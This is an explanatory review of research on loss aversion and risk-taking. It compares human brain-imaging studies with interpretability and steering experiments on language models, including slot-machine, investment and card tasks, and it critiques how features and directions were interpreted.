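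Across the nine chat models, estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. The standard human estimate is 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis found an average of about 1.96. If value is proportional to money, someone with a λ of 1.96 needs a possible gain of £19.60 to risk losing £10, while the models would need between £8.80 and £15.90. In the two models that Marks and Vollberg studied most closely, λ was reliably above 1 but small, at 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi and 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano.

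Most of the models mainly followed expected value. Five of them (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi) took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had the higher expected value and at most 10% of the time when it had the lower. Others were much less consistent. GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time even when it had the lower expected value. Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, and no formula fitted its choices well, so its λ means little.

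When the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value, most models chose the sure amount. They may have been avoiding variance or using a simple rule to break ties, and a model can do either without being loss averse.

The ratings did not reliably explain the choices. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains about twice as strongly as large losses, yet its choices followed expected value closely. This difference may arise because a choice always involves a comparison, so it does not prove that the model has separate values for ratings and choices. In Kimi and GPT-5 nano, the preference for gains mostly weakened or disappeared when the models could compare outcomes.

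Marks and Vollberg tested the connection more directly by including a model's earlier ratings in the prompt when it made its choices. For Kimi, a formula based on these ratings beat prospect theory when the researchers fitted one set of parameters to all 30 runs, but not when they fitted each run separately. For GPT-5 nano, the formula did not beat prospect theory either way.

### Reasoning and conversational models

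*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people on variations of three pairs of gambles. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose much like an agent that always maximises expected payoff. The leading reasoning models' choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with that agent's. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5.

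Neither group chose like people. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of only 0.42 with the human choices. The human choices had a correlation of just 0.14 with those of the payoff maximiser, probably because the gambles resembled classic ones in which people tend to depart from expected value.

Conversational models also changed their choices for reasons unrelated to value. The order of the options strongly affected what they chose, as did a request to explain the choice. Their choices also changed considerably when the researchers replaced stated odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, with a list of past payoffs. The choices of reasoning models changed much less.

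Ge and colleagues found that conversational models were very sensitive to whether the amounts were gains or losses, while reasoning models were not. People were less sensitive than conversational models. The researchers counted choices as consistent if they reversed when gains were switched to losses. A payoff maximiser's choices reverse because the better of two gains becomes the worse of two losses. Choices also reverse for someone who plays safe with gains and gambles with losses, as prospect theory predicts. They do not reverse for a model that always takes the safe option or always takes the first one listed. High sensitivity on this measure can therefore come from a fixed pattern of choice, so it does not show that conversational models have an exaggerated version of human loss aversion.

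The split between reasoning and conversational models seems to depend on training. Ge and colleagues compared closely related open models, such as the standard chat version of Qwen2.5-7B and a version trained for mathematics. The mathematics version behaved like a reasoning model, while the chat version behaved like a conversational one. If this pattern is general, one version of a model could show loss aversion while another does not.

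Neither of the two 2026 studies found that models choose the way people do. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, the OpenAI reasoning models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 also followed expected value closely, while the older chat model GPT-4o mini and the two Llama chat models followed it much less closely.

Ge and colleagues point out that earlier studies disagree about how far models follow prospect theory. Payne, whom they cite, claims in the subtitle of a 2025 paper that prospect theory "emerges in large language models". The studies may disagree partly because they differ on what counts as following the theory. In Marks and Vollberg's data, prospect theory was the best fit for the choices of eight of the nine chat models, even though λ was close to 1 in many of them. The theory has several parts, so a model's choices can fit the curvature of the value function without showing much loss aversion.

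### What a "loss aversion feature" would have to explain

A feature in a language model may well track losses if it is active when a prompt mentions a possible loss and its activity grows with the amount. To link the feature to loss aversion, a researcher would also have to show that the model gives losses more weight than equal gains when it chooses. If λ, the ratio of these two weights, is 1.02, the model has almost no loss aversion for the feature to explain.

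Steering could still raise that model's λ to 2. This would show that the model can behave as if it were loss averse, as it might if prompted to play a nervous investor, but not that it normally has a circuit for loss aversion.

The result could also depend on how the researcher asks. A search that used Kimi's ratings of single outcomes might find a feature that gives gains extra weight, while one that used ratings of the whole list might find a feature that gives slightly more weight to losses. In a conversational model, a feature that seems to favour safe options might only reflect which option came first. People's loss aversion varies with circumstances too. *The Effect of Wealth Shocks on Loss Aversion* found that people were more loss averse after a setback they thought their own decisions had caused. But in ordinary coin-toss tasks, people on average weigh losses about twice as heavily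 as gains, so neuroscientists have a fairly stable behaviour to explain.

A researcher would therefore need to measure λ first, in the same model and with the same style of prompt used to search for features. Some gambles should offer only gains, and each pair of options should appear in both orders. If λ is well above 1 throughout, it makes sense to look for a mechanism. The closest counterpart to Tom and colleagues' result would be an internal value signal that falls more steeply with losses than it rises with gains, with the largest difference in the models with the highest λ.

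## Separate signals for taking and avoiding risk

An investor who moves money from shares into bonds may have become less excited about possible gains or more worried about possible losses, and the decision looks the same either way. Some neuroscientists think separate brain signals promote risk-taking and caution, and that the balance between them influences what people choose. Researchers who had language models gamble reported a similar division between "risky" and "safe" features in the models.

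### Stocks and bonds in a scanner

Kuhnen and Knutson (2005), in *The Neural Basis of Financial Risk-Taking*, scanned 19 doctoral students as they chose repeatedly between two stocks and a bond. One stock was good and the other was bad:

| | Good stock | Bad stock | Bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of +$10 | 50% | 25% | |
| Chance of $0 | 25% | 25% | |
| Chance of −$10 | 25% | 50% | |
| Expected value | +$2.50 | −$2.50 | +$1 |
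| Variance (squared dollars) | 68.75 | 68.75 | 0 |

The students knew these odds but not which stock was which. They played 20 rounds of ten choices each, and the computer reassigned the good and bad stocks for each round. After each choice they saw what all three investments had paid. At the end they received a tenth of their winnings.

Someone who cares only about expected value should buy a stock once it is likely enough to be the good one. If that probability is q, the stock's expected value is:

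2.5q − 2.5(1 − q) = 5q − 2.5

A stock's expected payoff reaches the bond's $1 at q = 0.7. At the start, q is 0.5 for both stocks, so the bond is better. If one stock then gains $10 and the other loses $10, q rises to 0.8 for the winner, and the student should buy it. If the other stock pays nothing instead, q rises only to 0.67 and the bond is still better. Kuhnen and Knutson called it a risk-seeking mistake to buy a stock when the bond was better, and a risk-aversion mistake to buy the bond when a stock was better. The students made each kind of mistake in roughly a quarter to a third of the trials where it was possible.

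The researchers measured brain activity while the students looked at the options, before the signal to choose. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing a stock = c + w₁ × accumbens + w₂ × insula + other terms

The other terms included the student's earnings and the uncertainty about which stock was good. The weights depended on what the student had chosen in the previous trial:

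| | Previous choice was the bond | Previous choice was a stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus accumbens (w₁) | +0.59 | −0.05 |
| Anterior insula (w₂) | +0.19 | −0.79 |

Only +0.59 and −0.79 are clearly different from zero. Higher accumbens activity after a bond preceded a switch to a stock, and higher insula activity after a stock preceded a switch to the bond. The columns also seem to differ, since the reported statistics imply z-scores of roughly 2.3 for the accumbens and 2.9 for the insula. Accumbens activity preceded risk-seeking mistakes after a bond, and insula activity preceded risk-aversion mistakes after a stock.

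The researchers located both regions by their response to gains and losses, without using what the students chose next, so the selection did not guarantee this result. But the effect is small. The regressions explained about 30% of the variation in choices, and the brain measurements contributed only 1 percentage point of that.

The activity may also have followed the decision rather than influenced it, because a student could have decided before the signal to choose. Kuhnen and Knutson reply that accumbens activity would then have preceded every choice of a stock, not just those made after choosing a bond. However, a student who buys the same stock again may have decided earlier, when the last results appeared, leaving no new decision to detect.

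Wrong beliefs about q could explain the mistakes. A student who thought q was 0.8 when it was really 0.6 would make a "risk-seeking mistake" without liking risk. If activity in the accumbens follows expected value as the student sees it, it would also rise before such mistakes.

### Later support and complications

In *Nucleus accumbens activation mediates the influence of reward cues* (Knutson, Wimmer and colleagues, 2008), fifteen heterosexual men took more financial risk when they expected to see erotic pictures, and increased accumbens activity statistically accounted for part of the effect. The pictures carried no information about the investments, so this activity probably did not come from a belief that an investment was good. But expecting the pictures could affect many brain regions, so the experiment does not show that the accumbens caused the extra risk-taking.

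Wu and colleagues explain such results with the anticipatory affect model. They link accumbens activity to excitement and insula activity to anxiety. In this model, excitement encourages people to take a risk, anxiety encourages them to avoid it, and the choice depends on the balance between the two.

Other evidence fits this division less well. Reviews cited in *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used* link risk-taking to increased activity in both the accumbens and the anterior insula. The insula could still play a role in caution. If it tracks variance, it will tend to be more active when people gamble than when they play safe, because gambles have more variance. But for any one gamble, it could be more active in the people who are about to turn it down.

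Häusler, Kuhnen and colleagues (2018), in *Preferences and beliefs about financial risk taking*, looked for a connection to investing outside the laboratory. They scanned 157 working-age men, about 30% of whom said they traded stocks themselves, as they chose between a stock and a bond. In half the blocks of trials, participants could only gain. The bond paid €6, and the stock paid either €12 or nothing or, in a less risky version, either €10 or €2. In the other blocks, the amounts were losses. A stock could again be good or bad, but its expected value equaled the bond's in the first trial of each block, before participants had learned anything. Traders chose the stock in 63% of these first trials and non-traders in 53%.

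The researchers expected the traders to have more activity in the ventral striatum and vmPFC, and less in the anterior insula, when they chose the stock. Only insula activity differed, and only when participants could gain. Left insula activity accounted for 3% of the variation in who traded, and right insula activity for 4%. The p-values were 0.007 and 0.026, and neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for all the regions, trial types and task stages compared.

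The association between insula activity and stock trading remained after Häusler and colleagues controlled for income, education, financial knowledge and intelligence. When they added measures of risk tolerance and of optimism about risky outcomes, it disappeared in the left insula and weakened in the right. They conclude that the insula combines a person's risk preferences with their beliefs. But they had built these two measures from items associated with stock trading, which made the measures more likely to account for the insula's association with it. Because they analysed the difference in activity between choosing the stock and choosing the bond, the traders could have had either a weaker insula response to the stock or a stronger one to the bond.

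### Three senses of "separate"

Whether the brain has separate signals for taking and avoiding risk depends partly on what "separate" means. Two signals can be:

- in different places, if they depend on different regions, layers or features
- readable apart, if a researcher can work out the strength of each from the activity, whatever the strength of the other
- changeable apart, if a researcher can raise or lower one, along with the behaviour that depends on it, without changing the other

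Signals can be readable apart without being in different places. Suppose a system stores a signal t for taking risk and a signal a for avoiding it in two numbers:

r₁ = t + a, and r₂ = t − a

Each number mixes the two signals, but (r₁ + r₂)/2 gives t and (r₁ − r₂)/2 gives a. Adding the same amount to both numbers raises t and leaves a unchanged. Whether behaviour then changes depends on how the rest of the system uses these numbers.

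Kuhnen and Knutson's results support the view that the signals for taking and avoiding risk are in different brain regions, the striatum and the insula, although the reviews that link both regions to risk-taking weaken the case. Their results also give some support to the view that the two signals can be measured separately, because each region helped to predict choices when both were in the same regression. Häusler and colleagues found a difference in the insula but not in the striatum, which is weaker evidence that the signals are in different regions. None of these experiments altered a brain region directly, so none shows that one signal can be changed without changing the other.

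*The influence of insight on risky decision making and nucleus accumbens activation* describes an experiment in which stimulating accumbens cells that carry the D2 dopamine receptor immediately made risk-seeking rats risk-averse. In another experiment, blocking the D1 dopamine receptor in the accumbens made rats less keen on larger but uncertain rewards. Some accumbens activity therefore seems to reduce risk-taking and some seems to promote it, but a brain scan would blend the two. These results suggest that it may be possible to change risk-taking and risk avoidance separately within a single region, though neither experiment tested the insula.

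Choices between two options make such experiments harder to interpret. Someone who buys the stock more often buys the bond less often, so an intervention that makes them buy more stock could have strengthened t or weakened a. To find out which, a researcher could vary the possible gain and the possible loss independently, as Tom and colleagues did with coin tosses. If t responds to gains and a to losses, strengthening t should make choices depend more on the size of the gain without making them depend less on the size of the loss.

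### Language models at a slot machine

The closest study of language models began as a study of gambling. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave models $100 to play a simulated slot machine. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so the average return on each dollar is:

0.3 × 3 − 1 = −$0.10

A model would maximise its expected money by quitting at once. In half the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose how much to bet. Some prompts also included an instruction to double its money or maximise its rewards, or a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern. The table shows how often each model went bankrupt in the current version of the study, which covers six fairly small or old models.

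| Model | $10 bets | Model chooses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% |

Bigger bets use up $100 faster and could explain some of this difference, but in a further experiment on Llama, it came mainly from how long the model played. Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when every bet was $70, in 5% when it chose an amount up to $70 once and had to keep to it, and in 85% when it could choose a new amount every round, although its average bet was then only $31. With $70 bets, Llama often refused to play and seldom bet again after a first loss, so it averaged one round per game. When it could change its bet, it always bet again after a first loss and averaged 16 rounds.

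Adding a goal to the prompt also raised the bankruptcy rate by about 25 percentage points across the four commercial models. For Llama and Gemma combined, the increase was only 2 points and could be due to chance. In another test, the researchers told the models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping immediately was best. This reduced the gap between free and fixed betting from 76 to 40 points for Llama and from 20 to 2 points for Gemini.

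### "Safe" and "risky" features in the original version

The original version, from September 2025, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B. Llama played 6,400 games, went bankrupt in 211 and stopped voluntarily in 6,189. Using sparse autoencoders for layers 25 to 31, Lee and colleagues measured how much each feature's activity differed between the two groups:

d = (average in bankrupt games − average in stopped games) / standard deviation within the groups

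The paper reports 3,365 features with a reliable difference and a d above 0.3 or below −0.3. It calls those with a positive d "risky" and those with a negative d "safe".

The researchers then used activation patching. They set a feature to its average from one group of games, in the context of a game from either group, and watched what Llama did. They reported effects for 361 safe features and 80 risky ones. The caption of the relevant figure gives 1,366 as the number of features analysed, while the text gives 3,365. The average effects were:

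| Features patched | Stopping, in safe contexts | Stopping, in risky contexts | Bankruptcy, in risky contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | +29.6% | +28.4% | −14.2% |
| Risky | −6.4% | −7.8% | +11.7% |

The paper's summary of these results wrongly gives 29.6% as the reduction in bankruptcy from safe features. That figure is the increase in stopping in safe contexts. The reduction in bankruptcy was 14.2%.

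Each condition also had only 30 trials. If Llama stops half the time, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell which individual features have an effect. The total of 361 safe features is therefore uncertain, and so is the paper's conclusion that Llama is cautious by default, which is based partly on that total.

The original version concluded that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level", but the experiment included no human brain data. There is also no single human pattern for Llama to match. *A Systematic Review on Common and Distinct Neural Correlates of Risk-taking* found five studies of people with non-substance addictions that reported reduced risk-related activity in part of the left frontal lobe, and one that reported increased activity in the corresponding area on the right. One of those five also reported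 reduced activity in the lower part of the anterior cingulate cortex, and another reported increased activity in the upper part.

### Why features sorted by outcome fall into two groups

Any feature whose average differs between bankrupt and stopped games will count as "risky" or "safe", whatever it encodes, because the difference must be either positive or negative.

A feature that only tracks how much money the model has left could be a strong "safe" feature. If its average activity were 2 in bankrupt games and 8 in stopped games, with a standard deviation of 4, its d would be (2 − 8)/4 = −1.5, which is larger in magnitude than most of the examples in the original version. The prompt also displays a warning after three losses in a row. Bankrupt games contain more losing streaks, so a feature for the words of this warning would probably be "risky". A feature for the instruction to double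 the money could also be "risky" if that instruction leads to more bankruptcies.

Chance alone does not explain the 3,365 differences, because it would very rarely produce a d beyond 0.3 with groups of 211 and 6,189 games. But the games differ in balance, length, recent results and instructions, and a feature could track any of these.

Patching shows that a feature affects stopping, but not what information the feature carries, so a "safe" feature may simply encode how much money remains. If a researcher sets such a feature to its average from stopped games, Llama may quit as it would with a larger balance. The feature would then pass the causal test as "safe".

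Kuhnen and Knutson largely avoided this problem. They chose brain regions using one part of the data and tested them on another, and their regression controlled for earnings and uncertainty. Lee and colleagues add similar controls in the current version of their gambling study. They also acknowledge that a voluntary stop can follow either cautious play or a profitable run, so comparing voluntary stops with bankruptcies gives only a coarse measure of risk.

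### Reading the bets from the models' activations

The current version, from November 2026, makes more modest claims. It uses "addiction-like" as a label for behaviour and calls the evidence from the readouts correlational. It covers the internal activations of Llama and Gemma on three tasks: the slot machine, a choice among four investments, and a "mystery wheel" that the model can spin or leave.

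Lee and colleagues measured three aspects of betting. Betting aggression is the share of the balance that the model stakes, loss chasing is how strongly it raises its bets after losing, and extreme betting is staking at least half the balance. They removed the variation in each measure that the balance and the number of rounds could predict, then trained a linear regression to predict the rest from 200 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 22. R² is the share of the remaining variation that the regression predicts in new games.

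| Model | Task | Betting aggression (R²) | Loss chasing (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Slot machine | 0.167 | 0.059 |
| Gemma | Investment choice | 0.203 | not reliable |
| Gemma | Mystery wheel | 0.072 | 0.107 |
| Llama | Slot machine | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| Llama | Investment choice | 0.268 | not reliable |
| Llama | Mystery wheel | 0.070 | 0.145 |

For extreme betting, R² was 0.036 in Llama's slot-machine games and 0.307 in its investment choices.

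The activations contain some information about the next bet, but most of the variation remains unexplained. Part of this information comes from the history of the game, which is in the prompt. In Gemma's slot-machine games, the recorded history alone gave an R² of 0.140, the features alone 0.167, and both together 0.205. With many more variables added to the history, the benefit of the features depended on the split between training and test data. The features added 0.044 to R² when no game appeared in both sets, but only 0.002 when no game state did. The full activations, without the sparse autoencoder, added 0.059 with either split.

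All three indicators measure risk-taking, and none measures caution independently. A low value for betting aggression could mean weak attraction to the gamble or strong aversion to it. So the indicators can't show whether the signals for taking and avoiding risk can be read separately.

### Nearly perpendicular directions

Lee and colleagues also built a direction for each task that distinguished games ending in bankruptcy from games the model chose to stop. They compared these directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine between the slot machine and investment choice directions was 0.04 in both Gemma and Llama. In Gemma, the other two pairs each had a cosine of −0.03. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.02, so these values are close to what chance would give.

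Perpendicular probe directions don't show that each task has its own risk signal, because such directions can read the same information. Suppose two numbers in the residual stream always rise and fall together. If one probe used only the first number and another used only the second, the probes would make identical predictions even though their directions were perpendicular.

Something like this seems to happen in Gemma. The direction from the slot machine distinguished bankrupt from stopped games on the mystery wheel with an AUC of 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The direction from the mystery wheel had an AUC of 0.88 on the slot machine. Llama's results were less consistent. Its slot-machine direction worked moderately well on investments, but its investment direction did slightly worse than guessing on the slot machine.

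To look for a shared signal, the researchers combined the directions for all the tasks into a small subspace, with one dimension per task. They could use it to tell bankrupt from stopped games with an AUC of at least 0.865 on every task. However, the subspace includes each task's own direction, which almost guarantees a good result on that task. In a stricter test, they built a single axis from two tasks and tried it on the third. In layer 22 of Gemma, the AUC was 0.80 for the slot machine and 0.74 for the investment choice, but only 0.52 for the mystery wheel.

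Even this weak shared axis may partly reflect money. After the researchers removed the balance from Gemma's activations, the axis did worse than random directions on all three tasks. Llama's axis still did better than random directions, although on the investment choice the difference was only 0.006.

Lee and colleagues found that the sparse features that best predicted loss chasing on the slot machine did worse than a random baseline at predicting it on the mystery wheel. Features chosen on the mystery wheel also failed on the slot machine. For betting aggression, any two tasks shared 56% to 67% of their 200 best features in Gemma, but only 5.5% to 14% in Llama.

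### Changing the bets

The steering experiments compared three directions. Lee and colleagues built a betting direction from the model's own behaviour:

d = average activations before high bets − average activations before low bets

They first removed the part of each bet that the model's balance and the round number could predict, then used the top and bottom quarters of what remained. They took a readout direction from the sparse-feature regression for betting aggression. A balance direction tracked how much money the model had left.

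They added each direction to six consecutive layers at several strengths. One step in strength was 3% of the typical length of the activation vector. In other runs, they removed the direction. The table shows the change in the average bet, in percentage points of the balance.

| Direction | Adding one step (Gemma) | Removing it (Gemma) | Removing it (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | +4.6 | −3.7 | −5.2 |
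| Readout | +0.8 | −0.3 | −1.9 |
| Balance | +0.7 | +4.6 | −0.6 |

In Gemma, only the betting direction raised bets clearly more than random directions did, and removing it cut the average bet from 6.6% of the balance to 2.8%. In Llama, adding the betting direction also raised bets more than random directions did at the highest strength, although the comparison used only five random directions. The readout direction had no reliable effect on either model.

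The readout direction predicts bets but doesn't change them, apparently because of the sparse autoencoder. When the researchers fitted the same regression to Gemma's full activations, the resulting direction raised bets from 3.4% of the balance at a strength of −2 to 20.6% at +3. They had no random directions for comparison in that test, but the increase is large. The failure to change bets therefore applies to this set of sparse features, not to readouts in general.

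These results show that betting can be changed, but a single signal running from caution to risk could produce most of them. Such a signal would explain why adding the betting direction raises bets and removing it lowers them. The best hint of a separate signal for avoiding risk is the balance direction, because removing it made Gemma bet more. But adding it did not make Gemma bet less, removing it had no clear effect on Llama, and it tracks the money left rather than danger.

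Lee and colleagues also tested whether directions from one task would change behaviour on another. Before running the experiment on Gemma, they predicted the sign of the effect for ten main combinations of direction and task, and set a pass mark of eight. Seven predictions were correct, so the test failed by one. All three misses were on the mystery wheel, which Gemma already chose to spin 82% of the time, leaving little room for an increase.

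As predicted, the direction that makes Gemma bet more on the slot machine also makes it choose risky investments less often, so it is not a general signal for taking risk. Within the investment task, the direction for staking more money and the direction for choosing riskier options are largely opposed (cosine −0.67). Perhaps Gemma stakes less when it picks a riskier investment, as a careful investor might.

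## Whether one risk signal serves many tasks

If a brain has a risk circuit, or a model has a risk feature, the same signal should matter at a slot machine, in an investment and perhaps in answers to a questionnaire. Gemma's betting direction fails this test because its effect reverses between the slot machine and the investments. In people, non-neural measures of risk-taking agree poorly with each other, which is another reason to doubt that one signal serves many tasks.

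### How measures of risk-taking relate in people

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36. Twenty-two were self-reports of attitudes, such as how likely people were to go white-water rafting. Eight covered how often people did risky things, such as smoking. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them played for real money.

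Two of these tasks are common in research on risk. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a virtual balloon earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point and the player loses the money earned from that balloon. In the Columbia Card Task, a player turns over cards from a set of 32. Gain cards add points, while a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round.

The table shows the average correlation between pairs of measures, after adjustment for age, sex and study centre.

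| | Self-reports | Frequency of risky activities | Behavioural tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Frequency of risky activities | | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Behavioural tasks | | | 0.08 |

A correlation of 0.06 means that a self-report accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in people's results on a task. Frey and colleagues also ranked people from most to least risk-taking on each task, and the rankings were almost as inconsistent across tasks as random ones.

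Unreliable measures could explain some of this, because a task that gives different results for the same person on different days cannot correlate strongly with anything. When 109 people repeated the measures six months later, the average correlation between their old and new scores was 0.68 for self-reports but only 0.46 for tasks. The usual correction divides the observed correlation r by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

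corrected r = r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

With these averages, the correlation between self-reports and tasks rises from 0.06 to only about 0.11. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair of measures separately and still found a clear gap.

They also looked for a general factor of risk preference, R, similar to the general factor in intelligence research. Their model included R and seven specific factors, such as health risks and financial risks. Together these explained 31% of the variation in the 39 measures, and R accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. R was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months. It explained much of the variation in several self-reports and frequency measures, but little or none in the behavioural tasks. So people seem to have a general willingness to take risks, but the games that neuroscientists use in scanners hardly measure it.

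A much larger analysis by Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, also found low agreement. It combined surveys with 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The average correlation was 0.17 between measures and about 0.1 or less between different types of measure. Reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation among these correlations, so noise is unlikely to be the main reason they are low.

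Part of R may not be specific to risk. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, surveyed 760 people about their risky activities. A general preference for risk predicted how often people took risks when it was the only predictor, but not when the analysis also included other traits and preferences. Impulsivity and sensation seeking were the strongest predictors in that second analysis. Frey and colleagues' self-reports included questionnaires on both traits, which may be part of why so many measures correlate with R.

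### Brain activity in two tasks

For *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, researchers scanned 116 people from Frey and colleagues' sample. Each person did the balloon task and decided whether to accept 144 coin tosses similar to those in Tom and colleagues' experiment. Averaged over the group, the nucleus accumbens was more active for risky choices than for safe ones in both tasks. Yet people who pumped the balloon more did not accept more coin tosses, and the correlation of −0.16 was not significant.

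For each person, the researchers measured how much more active a region was for risky choices than for safe ones. In the balloon task, the safe comparison was a grey balloon that required no decision. The table shows how these differences correlated with each other and with behaviour.

| | Accumbens | Anterior insula | Anterior cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity in the two tasks | 0.22 | −0.17 | −0.14 |
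| Balloon activity and number of pumps | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.26 |
| Coin-toss activity and tosses accepted | −0.42 | −0.52 | −0.37 |
| Balloon activity and tosses accepted | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The three coin-toss correlations in the third row remained significant after correction for multiple tests, as did the second-row correlations for the accumbens and the anterior cingulate. Activity during the coin tosses was moderately related to accepting them, but activity in the same regions during the balloon task was not. With 116 people, the margin of error around a correlation of zero is about 0.18, so a weak link between the tasks could exist, but one as strong as those within the coin-toss task is unlikely.

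In all three regions, people who accepted more tosses had a smaller difference in activity between accepting and rejecting. These negative correlations in the accumbens don't fit well with the idea that it promotes risk-taking while the insula restrains it. One possible explanation is that these regions respond to unusual actions, since accepting is unusual for someone who mostly rejects, but the study did not test this.

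The researchers also tested whether brain activity correlated with R and the seven specific factors. The correlations averaged 0.001 and ranged from −0.21 to 0.23, and none was significant after correction. Brain measurements of this kind can be unreliable, which would weaken these correlations. But an unreliable measurement would also be a poor marker of a person's general willingness to take risks.

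Most scanning experiments on risk use money or points. Doehring, Erhard and Herrmann (2026), in *The neuronal dynamics of different types of incentives on risk-taking*, had 39 people inflate balloons to earn either money for themselves or bags of toys for children. People were slightly more careful when playing for toys, bursting 35% of the balloons compared with 39% when playing for money.

In both conditions, activity in the striatum and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex followed the chance of a burst more strongly when people made the decisions than when the computer did. Doehring and colleagues also name the left insula as a shared region, though it is not in their list of overlapping clusters. Only the right inferior parietal lobule, towards the back of the brain, differed reliably between the two conditions, responding more strongly for money.

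This suggests that much of the activity does not depend on earning money for oneself. But both conditions used the same balloons and the same decisions, so the shared activity could be specific to the balloon task. The result is also an overlap of group averages. The two-task study had such an overlap too, even though a person's activity in one task poorly predicted their activity in the other.

### Steering reports and choices in models

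People who say they take risks often do not take them in laboratory tasks, and language models have a similar gap. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model towards risk changes both what it reports and what it does. They used four models whose weights are public: Llama 3.1 and Ministral 3, with about 8 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3, with about 7 billion each.

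Each model did versions of the card and balloon tasks in which it stated in advance how many cards it would turn over or how many times it would pump the balloon. It also answered two questionnaires. The BFI-44 has 44 statements about personality and never mentions risk, so the researchers calculated a risk score from traits that are common in people who take risks, such as extraversion. On DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they would be to do each of 30 risky things.

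The researchers read the probability of each possible answer directly from the model. For the card task, they measured risk-taking as:

log-odds = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

They built steering directions in nine ways, which fall into four groups:

- task instructions (two methods), such as "Take maximum risks" minus "Be extremely cautious"
- the model's own choices (two methods), which compare its activations when it would turn over many cards, or pump many times, with those when it would do so only a few times
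- descriptions of a risk-taker (three methods), such as someone who "seeks thrills and adventure"
- personality profiles (two methods), which combine traits such as extraversion and openness without mentioning risk

Almost any push to a model's activations changes its answers a little, and some models are much easier to push than others. To allow for this, Kocielnik and colleagues also steered each model with eight random directions. They added and subtracted every direction at a matched strength, and called the difference between the two results the swing:

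effect = swing / standard deviation of the swings from random directions

They counted an effect only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 of these standard deviations from the random average. A test against zero would have been too lenient, because with 20 test conditions it could have counted a change of a fraction of a card as an effect. The table gives the median effect for each group.

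| Source of the direction | Behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The researchers also counted how many combinations of method, model and test passed the threshold. Descriptions and personality profiles changed self-report in 31 of 40 combinations and behaviour in none of 40. The models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 combinations but had little effect on self-report. Task instructions changed behaviour in 11 of 16 and self-report in 24 of 32. The DOSPERT effects are harder to compare across models because, on that test, a model's response to random directions poorly predicted its response to the others.

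Weak steering does not explain why the descriptions failed to change behaviour. Even when steering was eight times its usual strength, their average effect on behaviour stayed within the random range. Kocielnik and colleagues also put the same descriptions in the prompt, which affected the models much more than steering at the usual strength did, but self-report still changed far more than behaviour.

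### Cards, balloons and large numbers

A direction that changes behaviour in one task may have little to do with risk in general. Directions built from a model's own choices on one task kept only 7% of their effect on the other (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). For example, one direction from the card task had a typical swing of 0.85 on that task, which multiplies the odds of turning over more than half the cards by 2.3. On the balloon task, its typical swing was 0.12, which multiplies the odds of choosing more than half the maximum number of pumps by 1.1.

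The way the researchers built these directions could explain why they did not transfer. A model probably turns over more cards when there are fewer loss cards or larger gains. The directions may therefore carry information about how good the cards are, and adding them could make the model judge the cards more favourably without making it more willing to take risks. The balloon task has no loss cards, so this information would be of little use in it.

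The balloon measure also covers only a small part of what the models might have written, because plain numbers made up only about 4% of the probability for the model's next answer, compared with about 98% in the card task.

The main concern with task instructions is that the models may just have been choosing larger numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for surface cues such as task wording, quantities and rating scales. They made one by subtracting the instruction to turn over few cards from the instruction to turn over many. Neither instruction mentioned risk, but this direction moved choices in the card task about one and a half times as far as the direction from "Take maximum risks" did.

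The researchers then removed whatever each steering direction shared with the twelve surface directions. Task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behaviour (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), while the models' own choices kept 74%. Another way of averaging gives 14% for task instructions. The remaining average effect of task instructions stayed within the random range at every strength tested.

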